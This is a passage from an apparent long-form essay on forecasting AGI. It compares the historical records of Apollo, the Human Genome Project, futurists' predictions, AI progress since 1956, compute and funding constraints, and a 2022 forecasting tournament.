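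Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has done so since. Congress had paid about $25 billion to beat the Soviet Union, and the landings stopped because that goal had been met, not because of any technical obstacle. The Space Review adds that the Vietnam War and new social programmes were competing for the money. Even complete knowledge of rockets in 1969 would not have been enough to predict the next fifty years of lunar exploration.

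Clarke's later dates for Mars resemble the forecasts for fusion. In 1963 he expected a landing in 25 years, and in 1971 he expected one in 1994, 23 years away. In 2001, according to Flashbak's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts The World In 2100*, he admitted that the 1994 date had been wrong and put the landing in 2021, 20 years away.

### The human genome

The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with a plan to read all three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. Biologists already had a method, which Frederick Sanger published in 1977. They would break the DNA into overlapping fragments, read several hundred letters at a time and use the overlaps to put the fragments in order. But reading one letter cost several dollars, so the plan depended on the price falling. Many biologists opposed the project because they expected it to be dull and to take money from better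 research.

By 1998, more than halfway through the project's schedule, the laboratories had finished only about 6 per cent of the sequence. At a constant pace, the rest would have taken more than a century. Then faster machines became available, and a competitor, Craig Venter's company Celera, promised to finish by 2001. The public project brought its deadline forward to 2003 and met it, at a cost of about $2.7 billion, but the sequence covered only about 92 per cent of the genome. The missing parts, which are mostly repetitive, took until 2022.

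The price of sequencing kept falling long after the Human Genome Project ended. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. On average, the cost halved roughly every 14 months, faster than the price of computing fell over the same period.

Medicine changed much more slowly. When scientists announced a first draft of the genome in June 2000, President Clinton said it would revolutionise the treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected genetic diagnosis within ten years and "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in perhaps another 15 or 20. In 2010 Nina Paynter and colleagues tested 101 genetic variants linked to heart disease in about 19,000 women whom doctors had followed for 12 years. After the researchers adjusted for the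 usual risk factors, the variants did not help predict who became ill, and asking about family history worked better.

The difficulty was that most common diseases involve hundreds or thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect. Cheap sequencing has still been very useful for diagnosing rare diseases, choosing some cancer drugs and testing for Down's syndrome from a pregnant woman's blood. But regulators didn't approve the first treatment to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR until late 2023. It treats sickle-cell disease, and scientists had known the mutation that causes it since the 1950s.

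In his 1997 book *Visions*, the physicist Michio Kaku was right that DNA sequencing would advance quickly but wrong about the consequences. According to Physics World's *Predicting the impact of science* (1998), he assumed that sequencing would double every two years and concluded that this would eliminate many genetic diseases and let laboratories grow whole livers and kidneys. He expected harder diseases such as schizophrenia to take until after 2020. Doubling every two years would multiply sequencing by about 2,000 between 1998 and 2020. The price actually fell more than 100,000-fold between 2001 and 2020, yet surgeons still transplant livers from donors. Forecasts that go straight from cheaper compute to an economic transformation carry the same risk, because something other than compute may be the constraint.

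### What to count, and from when

People remember these three projects because they succeeded, so relying on them could make a forecaster too confident. President Nixon's "war on cancer" began in 1971, and some of its supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. The program had money and public support, but it rarely appears in lists of great projects. Davidson's list of 11 successful research fields has the same bias. A list of overdue technologies has the opposite bias, and forecasters can't calculate a success rate from either kind of list.

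The remedy is to choose cases by when they started. In 1994 the Congressional Research Service did roughly this for 30 large American science projects begun in the previous 15 years, whether they were complete, cancelled or still funded. The American Institute of Physics reported that every cancelled project had first become much more expensive (AIP 1994). Congress caused many of the overruns and delays by providing less money than the schedule required, which also happened to fusion. However, most of these projects were telescopes, accelerators and spacecraft whose designers knew how to build them, so their success rate would be too high an estimate for AGI.

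A later Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, compares the bomb and Apollo with the energy research that followed the oil crises of the 1970s. In 2008 dollars, the bomb cost about $22 billion, Apollo about $98 billion and the energy programmes about $118 billion over 35 years. Most people consider the energy programmes the least successful, although they cost the most. They spread their money thinly over many technologies, and their products had to compete with oil and coal, whereas the bomb and the Moon rocket had a single customer that hardly cared about the price.

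AGI must work at a cost comparable to a person's, whereas the equivalent of Apollo would be a machine that could do any cognitive task once, at any price.

How long these projects took depends on the starting date chosen. In the table, the founding idea is the measurement of radium's heat (1903) for the bomb, Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation (1903) for Apollo, and the structure of DNA (1953) for the genome.

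| Project | Approval or start | Target | Goal reached | Years from start | Years from founding idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | December 1942 | First half of 1945 | July 1945 | 2.5 | 42 |
| Moon landing | May 1961 | End of 1969 | July 1969 | 8 | 66 |
| Human genome | October 1990 | 2005 | April 2003 | 12.5 | 50 |

The projects look very fast when measured from their official start, but fairly ordinary when measured from the founding idea, which puts them closer to the 75-year median of Davidson's successes. Governments set the deadlines late, when scientists already knew a method that should work in principle. A deadline set for atomic power in 1933 would have been useless. Whether the record of these projects is encouraging for AGI depends largely on whether AI researchers are now where physicists were in 1942 or in 1933, and the two groups of forecasters disagree about that.

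Famous quotations are a selected sample too. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" is well known because events refuted it so soon. In 1989 most physicists also dismissed cold fusion, a supposed way to get nuclear energy at room temperature. Clarke expected a product based on something like it to go on sale in 2002. The physicists have been right for 37 years, but people rarely cite them as a lesson in forecasting.

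### Clarke's dated list

A complete list of someone's forecasts avoids part of this problem, and around 1960 Clarke published one that ran to 2100, with a date for every item. Alfonseca (2022), in *Predictions by Arthur C. Clarke until 2020 (and beyond)*, checked the 17 predictions dated 2020 or earlier. Three had come true on time or early: a space station (if Skylab and Salyut count), the Moon landing, and the discovery of what subatomic particles are made of, which came 25 years early. Four more had come true decades late, at least in part: machine translation, efficient batteries, the personal radio (as the mobile phone) and humanoid robots. The other ten had not happened, including fusion power, a Mars colony, weather control and conversation with whales.

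Clarke was therefore right 18 per cent of the time if the date counts and 41 per cent if it doesn't. When he was wrong, he was nearly always too optimistic. Apart from the subatomic particles, the only clear case where he was too pessimistic was biological engineering, which he expected in 2030 but which began around 1980.

Reviewers disagree even about single predictions. Clarke's list included artificial intelligence by 2000. Physics World and Alfonseca counted this prediction as a miss, and Alfonseca thought the kind of AI Clarke meant might be impossible. But The Engineer's *We are on a road to somewhere* called the prediction spot-on, taking it to mean the start of AI.

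In 2001 Clarke produced another list, which he presented as possible futures. It had the last coal mine closing in 2006, complete control of matter at the atomic level in 2015 and human-level AI in 2020, none of which happened on time. Kurzweil (2001), in *Arthur C. Clarke Offers His Vision of the Future*, thought the energy predictions were at least a decade too early but praised those about intelligent machines and nanotechnology.

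### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that long-range forecasts are usually worthless. To test this, he commissioned the research firm Arb to score predictions that three science fiction writers, Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein, had made in their non-fiction about events at least 30 years ahead. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. The table shows the results he reported in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), alongside the results under a stricter rule.

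| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ambiguous left out | Share right, ambiguous counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Some of the correct predictions are impressive. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their phone screens, but he also expected cars to hover a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky rated Asimov's predictions quite impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and concluded that the overall record was fine. Epoch AI took a similar view in 2026.

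The programmer Dan Luu reached nearly the opposite conclusion the same year. He went through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored those whose predictions were precise enough to score. Kurzweil got 7 per cent right, Kaku 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 per cent.

Much of the gap comes from who was scored. Luu accepts that the three novelists would still do much better than the futurists he scored, even under his own scoring rules. Professional futurists need bold predictions to sell books, whereas Clarke often made modest ones, such as that the first spacecraft to reach the planets would be unmanned and would not land.

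The scoring rules also affect the results. Luu counts a near miss as a miss, but the table shows that this alone lowers the novelists' scores by only 4 to 9 percentage points. The definition of a prediction may be a larger problem. Luu leaves out anything that an author said "may" happen, while Arb gave Asimov full credit for a passage of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer asked a language model to find the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov, and it found from 6 to 17 on different attempts. A more consistent model found 15, of which 10 matched Arb's. It gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb, though it was generally harsher.

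Kurzweil is the only forecaster both reviews cover, and his score has ranged from 86 per cent, by his own count, to about 3 per cent. Volunteers rated 105 of his 1999 predictions about 2019 on a scale from true to false, and about 12 per cent of their ratings were "true". Luu rightly objected that the volunteers chose which predictions to rate, so adding up the ratings means little. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three of the 105 came out as true. Karnofsky openly reported that false or weakly false ratings outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one, but still called Kurzweil's record somewhere between mediocre and fine.

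Luu's strict rule is more useful for dating AGI, since a forecast of 2030 that comes true in 2060 is a bad forecast of timing. Karnofsky's looser rule suits the question of whether people can see roughly what is coming. His data can hardly be used for timing, because most of the novelists' predictions had no clear date and Arb usually filled in the author's average. Only 18 of the 389 predictions that Arb could score as right or wrong were difficult, purely about technology and clearly dated. Eleven of those were right, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

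Luu also looked at why the futurists failed. Many had exaggerated an exponential trend and assumed it would continue. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would add more than a year every year within a decade. The true figure was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. The people who predicted well, such as Microsoft's executives in the 1990s, knew their subject in detail. But Luu picked these successes from memory, so they may be another biased sample, and Rutherford was wrong about atomic energy even though he knew more about the nucleus than anyone.

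Karnofsky expects today's AI forecasters to do better than the novelists, because they spend thousands of hours on their reports and state probabilities. Luu replied that careful work cannot make a model reliable if its main input is a guess. He found that the chance of transformative AI by 2100 in Cotra's *Biological Anchors* ranged from 34 to 88 per cent depending on how much cheaper computing became, and that nobody with deep knowledge of computer chips had estimated this price drop.

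Stating probabilities does fix one fault of older forecasts, which often left readers to infer how confident the forecaster was. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a celebrated book of forecasts for the year 2000, and about 45 per cent of them came true. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, reads Kahn and Wiener as claiming 90 to 95 per cent confidence, and by that standard they failed. If they had given each forecast a probability of 45 per cent, their confidence would have roughly matched their accuracy.

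## Artificial intelligence from 1956 to 2026

For about fifty years, AI had a record much like fusion's. Leading researchers promised human-level machines within a decade or two, the dates passed without them, and governments and investors twice withdrew much of their money. The case for expecting AGI before other moonshot technologies rests mainly on what has happened since 2012.

### Early promises and two collapses in funding

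The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop expected ten carefully chosen scientists to make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation".

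A computer first beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Other forecasters did no better. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of human-level AI from several decades and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Fusion forecasters have tended to give a similar range.

The first collapse in funding began with machine translation. American agencies had spent about $20 million on it by 1966, when a committee reported that computers translated more slowly and less accurately than people and cost about twice as much. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Britain then limited its support for AI to a few universities, and the American defence department also cut its AI spending.

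Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied thousands of rules collected from interviews with specialists. One of them checked computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it an estimated $25 million a year. But expert systems were expensive to update and failed badly on cases their designers had not foreseen. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and in 1992 Japan ended a ten-year project that had cost about $400 million and had not produced the machines it had planned, which were meant to reason and converse. Expert systems made money even though the method had little room left to improve, which shows that revenue does not guarantee further progress.

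### Self-driving cars

In 1995 a Mercedes fitted out by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns drove itself most of the way from Munich to Denmark and back. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to have self-driving cars within five years. Ford planned to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, but abandoned the plan in 2022. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

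Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in the suburbs of Phoenix. It provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. In February 2026 it announced that it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Americans make several hundred million car journeys a day, so Waymo provided only about one in 10,000 of them.

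Regulation caused part of the delay, about five years according to Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Rare events caused most of the rest. A car that can handle 99 per cent of junctions still needs a driver, and engineers took many years to deal with the remaining 1 per cent. AI also learns to drive very slowly. According to Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, teenagers learn 10,000 times faster than Waymo.

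Self-driving cars are probably a better comparison for AGI than fusion, because they use similar methods and several of the same companies built them. Their history suggests that decades can pass between an impressive demonstration and a product that needs no supervision. But a chatbot or coding assistant is worth paying for even when someone has to check its work, so its makers can earn money long before it is reliable.

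### Performance that improves predictably

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in an annual image-recognition contest. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training gradually changes them so that the network's outputs better match the examples. Their network was wrong on 15 per cent of images when allowed five guesses for each, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry. The method was decades old but had lacked examples and compute. The Toronto team supplied the compute with two graphics cards made for video games.

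Chatbots rely on larger networks called language models. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its average error is called the loss. Researchers at DeepMind (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that a simple formula fits the loss well. For a model with N parameters that has read D tokens,

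loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Text is never completely predictable, so the loss cannot fall below 1.69 however much a model is trained. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Increasing both tenfold lowers the loss to 1.81 but takes a hundred times as much compute, because compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. The returns diminish steeply, but a developer can estimate them from small models before paying to train a large one.

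Nobody can calculate a model's abilities from its loss as easily. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses of the company's models on a different set of text. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a loss of about 0.99. This makes it about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4, which could usefully reason in steps, reached about 0.91. Below 0.8, or about 2.2 equally likely tokens, OpenAI's models became very strong at mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Nobody knows what loss would be low enough for AGI either.

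Loss also misses much of the recent progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and developers reward its successes. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives figures from Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

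| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. They scored far above GPT-4o, although their loss was practically the same, and also outscored GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss.

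Larger pretraining runs had begun to disappoint. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, describes press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were unhappy with their latest large runs, and that OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4 improved on it much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. TheZvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then fell sharply in 2026. OpenAI's set of test text is small, so the exact shape of the loss curve may be partly an artefact.

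Overall AI progress sped up after reasoning models appeared in September 2024, though a forecaster who tracked only pretraining that year might have compared AI to tokamaks after 1995. Epoch AI calculates that its capability index then rose by 14 points a year for the best reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models. Its report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. When pretraining slowed, AI developers had another method ready that cost little to try.

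### Cheap experiments and falling costs

AI research can be cheap. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2025 came from better models and how much from better text. For each year they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, and they trained small models using many combinations of the two. Each of the largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, which one AI chip of a kind common in 2024 can do in about seven hours, for perhaps $20 in rent.

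Patel and Han found that better training text had cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs had cut it 3.7-fold. Together, these improvements cut it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han suspect that tests on small models understate the value of better designs, whose main benefit was to make very large training runs possible.

Other estimates are higher. An older calculation found that the compute needed for a given result fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) put many tests on one scale and estimated about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16- to 60-fold by looking at the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and by including training after pretraining. Some of those efficient models may have learned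 from the outputs of stronger ones, which takes less compute than reaching a level of ability first. Even at threefold a year, the compute needed would fall a thousandfold in little more than six years.

Kaplan writes that AI capabilities have grown in recent years mainly through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more compute. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time. Outsiders had usually overestimated the number. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress to algorithms. Compute still matters because researchers need it to find better methods, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource".

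AI increasingly helps with the research too. Exame's *Esse jovem de 16 anos fez o Claude criar slides* (2026), a Brazilian news article, reported that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026 and led 26 per cent of the measured research and development work in August, according to an experimental company index. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one part of the work and experiments still take compute.

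METR later made a much higher estimate, that Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier rate, but outsiders cannot check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying that the details would help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as adding that, according to METR's findings, AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

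### A technology that helps pay for itself

AI companies sell each partial version of what they are trying to build and use the resulting income and investment to build the next one, whereas a fusion company has no electricity to sell until its reactor works.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Banks on Increased AI Demand for 28% Growth Jump* says Anthropic was reported in November 2025 to expect revenue of up to $70 billion in 2028, compared with about $5 billion in 2025. Anthropic nearly reached that pace two years early. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which cites the stock-market filing of 2 November 2026.

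Anthropic took in $33.2 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, which implies a total of about $19 billion. Revenue therefore covered the computing for both training and serving customers, with money left for salaries and other costs. The company still reported a net loss of $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*.

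The operating result is a better guide. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* lists two third-quarter costs, $5 billion for computing capacity that the company had to buy at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching donations. On these figures, Anthropic is close to covering its operating costs.

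Anthropic has committed to spending $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, which is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. About $70 billion of this, roughly a year's revenue at that pace, is due within twelve months. The company holds $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it can pay the early bills, but it can pay the later ones only if sales keep growing fast or investors keep lending. Growth slowed from more than 140 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, which is still extraordinary for three months.

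### What AI could do in 2025 and in late 2026

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI systems on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often judges find the result at least as good as the professional's. The best system at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

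The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent on the standard version of the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent, and 100 per cent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models.

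METR's best-known measure is the length of software task, in hours of a human programmer's work, that a model can complete about half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the length doubled about every five months. But METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the collection. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, managed at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that measurement was still getting harder.

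| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard version | under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (November 2026) |
| Length of software task | 4 minutes (March 2023) | about 12 hours (February 2026) |

In mathematics, tests have become almost unnecessary. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described other AI proofs that autumn. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems even a slightly better approximation than the standard one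 is too hard to compute. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

These results appeared suddenly. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. After an improvement in pretraining brought the loss to about 0.76, the models began answering long-standing questions one after another. Simon and Newell's prediction of an important new theorem has therefore come true, nearly six decades late. Davidson gave mathematical conjectures a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year. That figure described a period when only people were working on them, and it is now much too low for famous conjectures.

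### How AI researchers changed their forecasts

Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed AI researchers on when machines will outperform people at every task. The median forecast barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but moved to 2047 in 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, the forecast date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey.

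AI researchers' expected wait therefore fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Estimates of the wait for fusion power fell by only a year and a half in the thirty years to 2023. If AI researchers had kept predicting the same wait, as many earlier forecasters did, their predicted date would have moved later with each survey.

The drop in 2023 should not count as precise evidence, though. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, and some respondents may have been reacting to the excitement. The forecast date for full automation also moved by 48 years in one year, which suggests that few respondents had a firm estimate. The surveys do show that AI improved faster than the people who build it expected, which has rarely happened with fusion.

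### Work that is hard to check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones.

Such a gap is to be expected because a developer using reinforcement learning needs to grade millions of attempts. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was wise, and people may never agree on whether an essay is good. AI has advanced most in mathematics and coding, where grading is easiest. The famous proofs of 2026 are therefore weaker evidence for AGI than they seem.

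The Remote Labor Index is more relevant here, because people judge the work and much of it has no single right answer. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in thirteen months shows that progress is not confined to tasks a computer can grade. The gap may still be growing, since ability on checkable tasks may be improving faster. Even the best model fell short of the professional on most projects.

Freelance projects are also better defined than most jobs, because they come with written instructions and end when the client has the files. Lee points out that tasks at work often depend on other tasks and people, that the goals can change, and that sometimes nobody has decided what needs doing. AI has improved greatly at projects that companies can outsource to freelancers, but there is much less evidence about the work they can't outsource, which AGI would also have to do.

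### Chips, power and money

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that AI grew so fast partly because much of what it needed already existed. In 2022 factories were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and could easily switch to AI chips. Vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work took place on computers. The world's AI computing capacity has since increased a thousandfold, or about fivefold a year.

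The chip industry can switch its existing factories to AI only once. Further growth requires new factories, power stations and data centres, which take years to build. *My AI Opinions* forecasts a worldwide shortage of compute around 2028, and a milder one has already begun. Anthropic usually books its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter of 2026 it had to pay much higher prices because customers wanted more than it had booked.

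A shortage of electricity would affect some parts of AI development much more than others. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs very roughly 100 gigawatt-hours on chips from 2024, about what 10,000 American homes use in a year. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that repeating the whole past expansion of reinforcement learning would take five times the electricity the world now generates in a year, more than a million times what that run needs. His calculation is a good reason to doubt that developers can sustain past progress through reinforcement learning alone. The limit he describes would not prevent training runs of the size Anthropic used in 2026, though a company also needs power for experiments and for its customers.

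Funding could run short before electricity does. Meta alone expected to invest $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to Exame, and few companies could sustain that without large returns. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. If investors stopped lending, Anthropic could not meet its commitments, and the field might shrink as it did in the 1970s and 1980s.

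AI would start from a much stronger position than it had then. Customers now pay tens of billions of dollars a year for AI products, and better methods would keep lowering the cost of a given result. But progress would probably slow, because researchers need compute to find those methods. Forecasts of AGI within two or three years depend less on the outcome, because companies have already paid for much of the equipment they would use.

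### The argument from slow learning

*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum essay from November 2025, gives AGI less than a 1 in 1,000 chance by the end of 2032. It defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little experience, which today's AI does badly. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of play to reach the top level of the computer game *StarCraft II*. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to 35 would have played for about 23 years, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

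Developers can make up for slow learning with more data, but for many skills the data don't exist. The essay cites private psychotherapy sessions, closed-door negotiations, and factory tools that nobody has filmed. It adds that nearly every job requires adapting to new circumstances, which past data can't include. It argues that scaling up would not help, because larger models hardly get better at handling anything unfamiliar.

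The essay also made a testable claim. It asked why language models, which had read nearly everything ever written, had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, and doubted that a million times more data and compute would change this. Within about a year, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster persuaded by the essay's argument in 2025 should now have much less confidence in it, because the lack of such ideas was its main evidence that AI could not go beyond its training.

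ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of quick learning, because each game is new to the player. The leading models went from almost complete failure to 79 per cent in eight months. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, so the score probably overstates how well AI copes with entirely unfamiliar tasks. Even so, the essay implied there would be hardly any improvement.

Part of the essay's argument still holds. Better methods produced much of the recent progress, so it may be right that scaling alone would not have been enough. AI also still needs far more data than a person does. For common skills this matters less than it seems, because a company can train a model once and run millions of copies, whereas every human apprentice starts from the beginning, but it is a serious obstacle for a skill that only a few people have and nobody has written down. Patel and Han raise a related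 worry about pretraining, where progress has depended heavily on better text. That source of progress will end if AI-generated text turns out to be a poor substitute, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

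## A 2022 forecasting tournament on AI and climate technology

Fusion has taken longer than most forecasters expected, while AI has recently improved faster than expected. But different people made these forecasts in different decades, so the contrast might be due to differences between the forecasters rather than the technologies. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same group of people about AI and climate technology. By mid-2025 it was clear that the group had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in two climate technologies.

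### Participants, incentives and questions

The Forecasting Research Institute called the project the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament because it mainly concerned threats to humanity's survival from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts on one of the threats.

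In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, called the experts a convenience sample, meaning people who happened to hear of the project and wanted to spend four months on it. The institute chose more experts on AI than on climate change because it had more questions about AI. The experts were younger than people might imagine, and some had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. The experts may not be typical of AI researchers in general.

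Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing other teams' forecasts. They typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

The institute set money aside to reward accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to score best by stating what they believe. One common rule gives a forecaster who states probability p a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 30 per cent expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 30 per cent, 0.25 for saying 50 per cent and 0.30 for saying zero. A small payment in 2100 would motivate few people to work harder, so on distant questions the institute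 rewarded participants for predicting the answers of superforecasters and experts.

Everyone forecast the long-term risks, but each participant had to answer only a random selection of the 45 shorter-term questions. The group that forecast the price of hydrogen therefore differed somewhat from the group that forecast AI's test scores, though both came from the same pool. The institute counts 172 questions, apparently because many covered several dates, and 38 of them had known answers by mid-2025. These were about AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, but not fusion or nanotechnology.

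### AI beat the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved. For the three test scores, this is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one.

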